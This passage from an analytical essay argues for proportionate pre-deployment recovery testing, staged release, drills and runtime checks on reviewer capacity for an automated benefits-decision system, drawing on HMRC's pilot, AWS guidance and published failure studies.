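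The failures that Yuan and colleagues studied raise a similar problem. At least one of the projects already had its own error-injection framework, which had probably missed the failures sampled from that project. Passing a recovery test therefore proves less than it seems to, but the test is still useful because many of the worst failures came from mistakes that a very simple test would have found. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

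Passing a test can also create false confidence. HMRC's pilot led to an estimated return of £14 for every £1 spent, and a government board recommended wider use, but HMRC then changed the process that the pilot had tested. Google reports that plenty of testing did not prevent an outage of its Calendar service, because the tests did not follow the same path as real use. Publishing the test conditions with the result only partly helps, because managers may remember only that the system passed. Xu, for example, states that stopping a program on purpose is not equivalent to an arbitrary power or hardware failure.

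The cost would probably fall hardest on small providers. Some testing is cheap, since 98% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied needed no more than three machines to reproduce. Building a set of claims with known correct answers costs more. If it cost 200,000, a provider with 20 customers could recover the money by charging each of them 10,000, but a provider with one customer would have to charge that customer the full amount. Public bodies could reduce this disadvantage by sharing test claims and fault injectors. A weaker test for small firms would be harder to defend, because a claimant loses the same amount from a failure whoever built the system.

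Delay has a cost too if the new system is better than what it replaces. Suppose it would make ten fewer wrong decisions a day. At 50 units of harm each, every day of delay costs 500 units. A stale table that goes unnoticed for ten working days causes about 380 wrong decisions, or 19,000 units. A test that delays the launch by 30 working days therefore has to prevent

(30 × 500) ÷ 19,000 ≈ 0.79

such incidents, on average, over the life of the system. If the delay is only five days, the figure falls to 0.13. The office should therefore run as much of the test as possible alongside its other preparations.

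Providers also object, correctly, that they can't test the office's staff or data. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose assessing the institution that receives a system on five points: its approval procedures and daily work, its data, its capacity for human oversight, its long-term funding and its legal position. The result determines whether the system should stay in internal validation, enter a limited pilot or go into broader use.

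Legara and colleagues base this framework on two projects in a large public education system. One estimated young pupils' body measurements from photographs, and its wider use depended partly on whether schools could refer the children it identified to qualified staff. They acknowledge that two cases can't validate the framework. But HMRC's experience supports the point about oversight, because a check that had worked in the pilot disappeared when the people who could do it were unavailable. The sensible reply to providers is to divide the test and make the office responsible for its part.

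Finally, systems change after release, which is a good objection to testing only once before launch, but also a reason to repeat the test after important changes.

### Forms a requirement could take

| Requirement | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documented plan | Someone has considered the fault and assigned responsibility | The plan may not work |
| Test with published results | How the system responded to the listed faults | The tester may choose easy faults |
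| Pass mark for each fault class | Whether the response stayed within a limit set beforehand | The limit may be too lenient |
| Staged release | How the system handles real claims while few people depend on it | Real people bear the harm, and rare faults may not occur |
| Repeated drills in use | Whether recovery still works after changes | Drills take staff time and can cause disruption |

A plan is the cheapest option and can still expose gaps. Punzi and colleagues, for example, ask providers whether faults in outside systems could affect theirs. Poretschkin and colleagues go further by requiring tests and expecting developers to justify the ones they choose.

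A pass mark needs a time limit. Under the rule that Paduraru and colleagues propose, the system must detect every fault within w steps and take corrective action within another w′ steps:

fault at t → detection at t′ ≤ t + w → action at t″ ≤ t′ + w′

The final output must still meet its requirements. The office could use minutes instead of steps. It would also need the cases Zhang and Liu call for, in which the system must continue.

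Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, recommends that customers who build AI agents require recovery tests before deployment. Its *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* tells them to specify, for each failure, which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. Their release software should block deployment if a test fails. It also calls for fault-injection experiments at least once a month and for quarterly exercises in which staff respond to failures under time pressure.

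AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* advises customers to write a new test after each real incident. It also advises testing disruptions to the business process, such as a delayed approval or a changed input format, which can cause wrong results while every component appears healthy. AWS sells the fault-injection tools it recommends and gives no data on whether requiring these tests before deployment prevents incidents. Customers also set their own pass criteria, so they can make the tests easy to pass.

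Staged release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can reach. In the six weeks from 15 September 2025, HMRC opened about 21,400 enquiries. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it opened 50 a week, equivalent to 300 over six weeks. It also checked the quality of every case and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. However, the 2025 rollout had also started small, with 200 to 400 enquiries a week. HMRC's performance measures focused on ineligible claims and savings, and the expansion went ahead. A staged release therefore needs a measure of harm and a rule for when to stop.

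Drills address the fear of decay most directly. *Cold Paths* (2021), an engineer's blog post, passes on the advice to choose randomly between the main path and the fallback for each request, so that both stay in use. At the benefits office, this would give some claimants a cruder decision by chance. The office could instead calculate every award both ways, issue only the main system's answer, and occasionally rehearse the full process to cover letters and payments.

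A rehearsal can also reveal unexpected dependencies. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a 2017 outage that logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. Google's teams had expected to manage the repair through its chat and video services.

### Conditions the system checks in operation

A test in March can't establish that reviewers who handled 80 claims a day will be free in November. Zabolotnii proposes a "runtime assurance contract" that checks such conditions before each consequential action. If a required check fails or gives no result, the system can't act, however good its other results are. One check covers reviewer capacity, so if no qualified reviewer can respond before the deadline, the system holds the case or stops. An approval also lapses if the evidence or the rules change before the action.

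The alternative is to add up risk scores. In one published example, three warning signs have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system blocks an action only when the total reaches 0.6, so a single serious warning can never block one. On Zabolotnii's constructed cases, this rule let through 56 of 63 changes that it should have blocked. When Zabolotnii lowered the threshold below the smallest weight, the score made the same decisions as the contract, so the danger is in letting good results offset a failed check.

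The contract has not been shown to improve decisions in a deployed system. Zabolotnii also warns that a rule that blocks whenever there is any doubt can cause harm by delaying care or denying services. The benefits office would have to combine such a rule with emergency payments.

### A proportionate gate for the benefits office

The supplier should test the software, and the office should test its own data, reviewers and payments. Someone outside both teams should choose a few extra faults and keep them secret until the test. HMRC's internal audit found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and staff had agreed at a workshop to move the job check. The benefits office should therefore name one official who can block the launch.

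| Test | Who runs it | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stale income table | Office | At most ten wrong automated decisions take effect, and the office later corrects them all |
| Scanner misreads payslips | Office, with its reviewers | Referrals stay within 80 a day, and the office holds the other doubtful claims and notifies the claimants |
| Model provider goes down | Supplier | The payslip rules take over within ten minutes at the busiest hour |
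| Crash just after a payment | Supplier and office | Every claimant receives exactly one payment |
| No fault | Supplier and office | The system decides claims normally, without a surge of referrals |

These limits are illustrative, and the number of runs should depend on the failure rate the office will accept. If the system passes, it could start with 30 automated claims a day while the old process handles the rest, so that reviewers can check every decision. The office would raise the daily number only after claimants have had time to respond to their letters. Decisions that stop a payment should be automated last and should always give the claimant a month's notice.

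Any of these events should trigger a retest:

- the supplier changes the model, the rules or the fallback;
- a data source changes its format or the period it covers;
- someone removes a check or moves it to a later stage;
- new reviewers replace experienced ones, or their number falls;
- a real fault occurs that the tests did not predict.

The retest can also be proportionate to the change. After a routine software update, the office could rerun the automated tests overnight. If half of its reviewers leave, it needs a rehearsal with their replacements.
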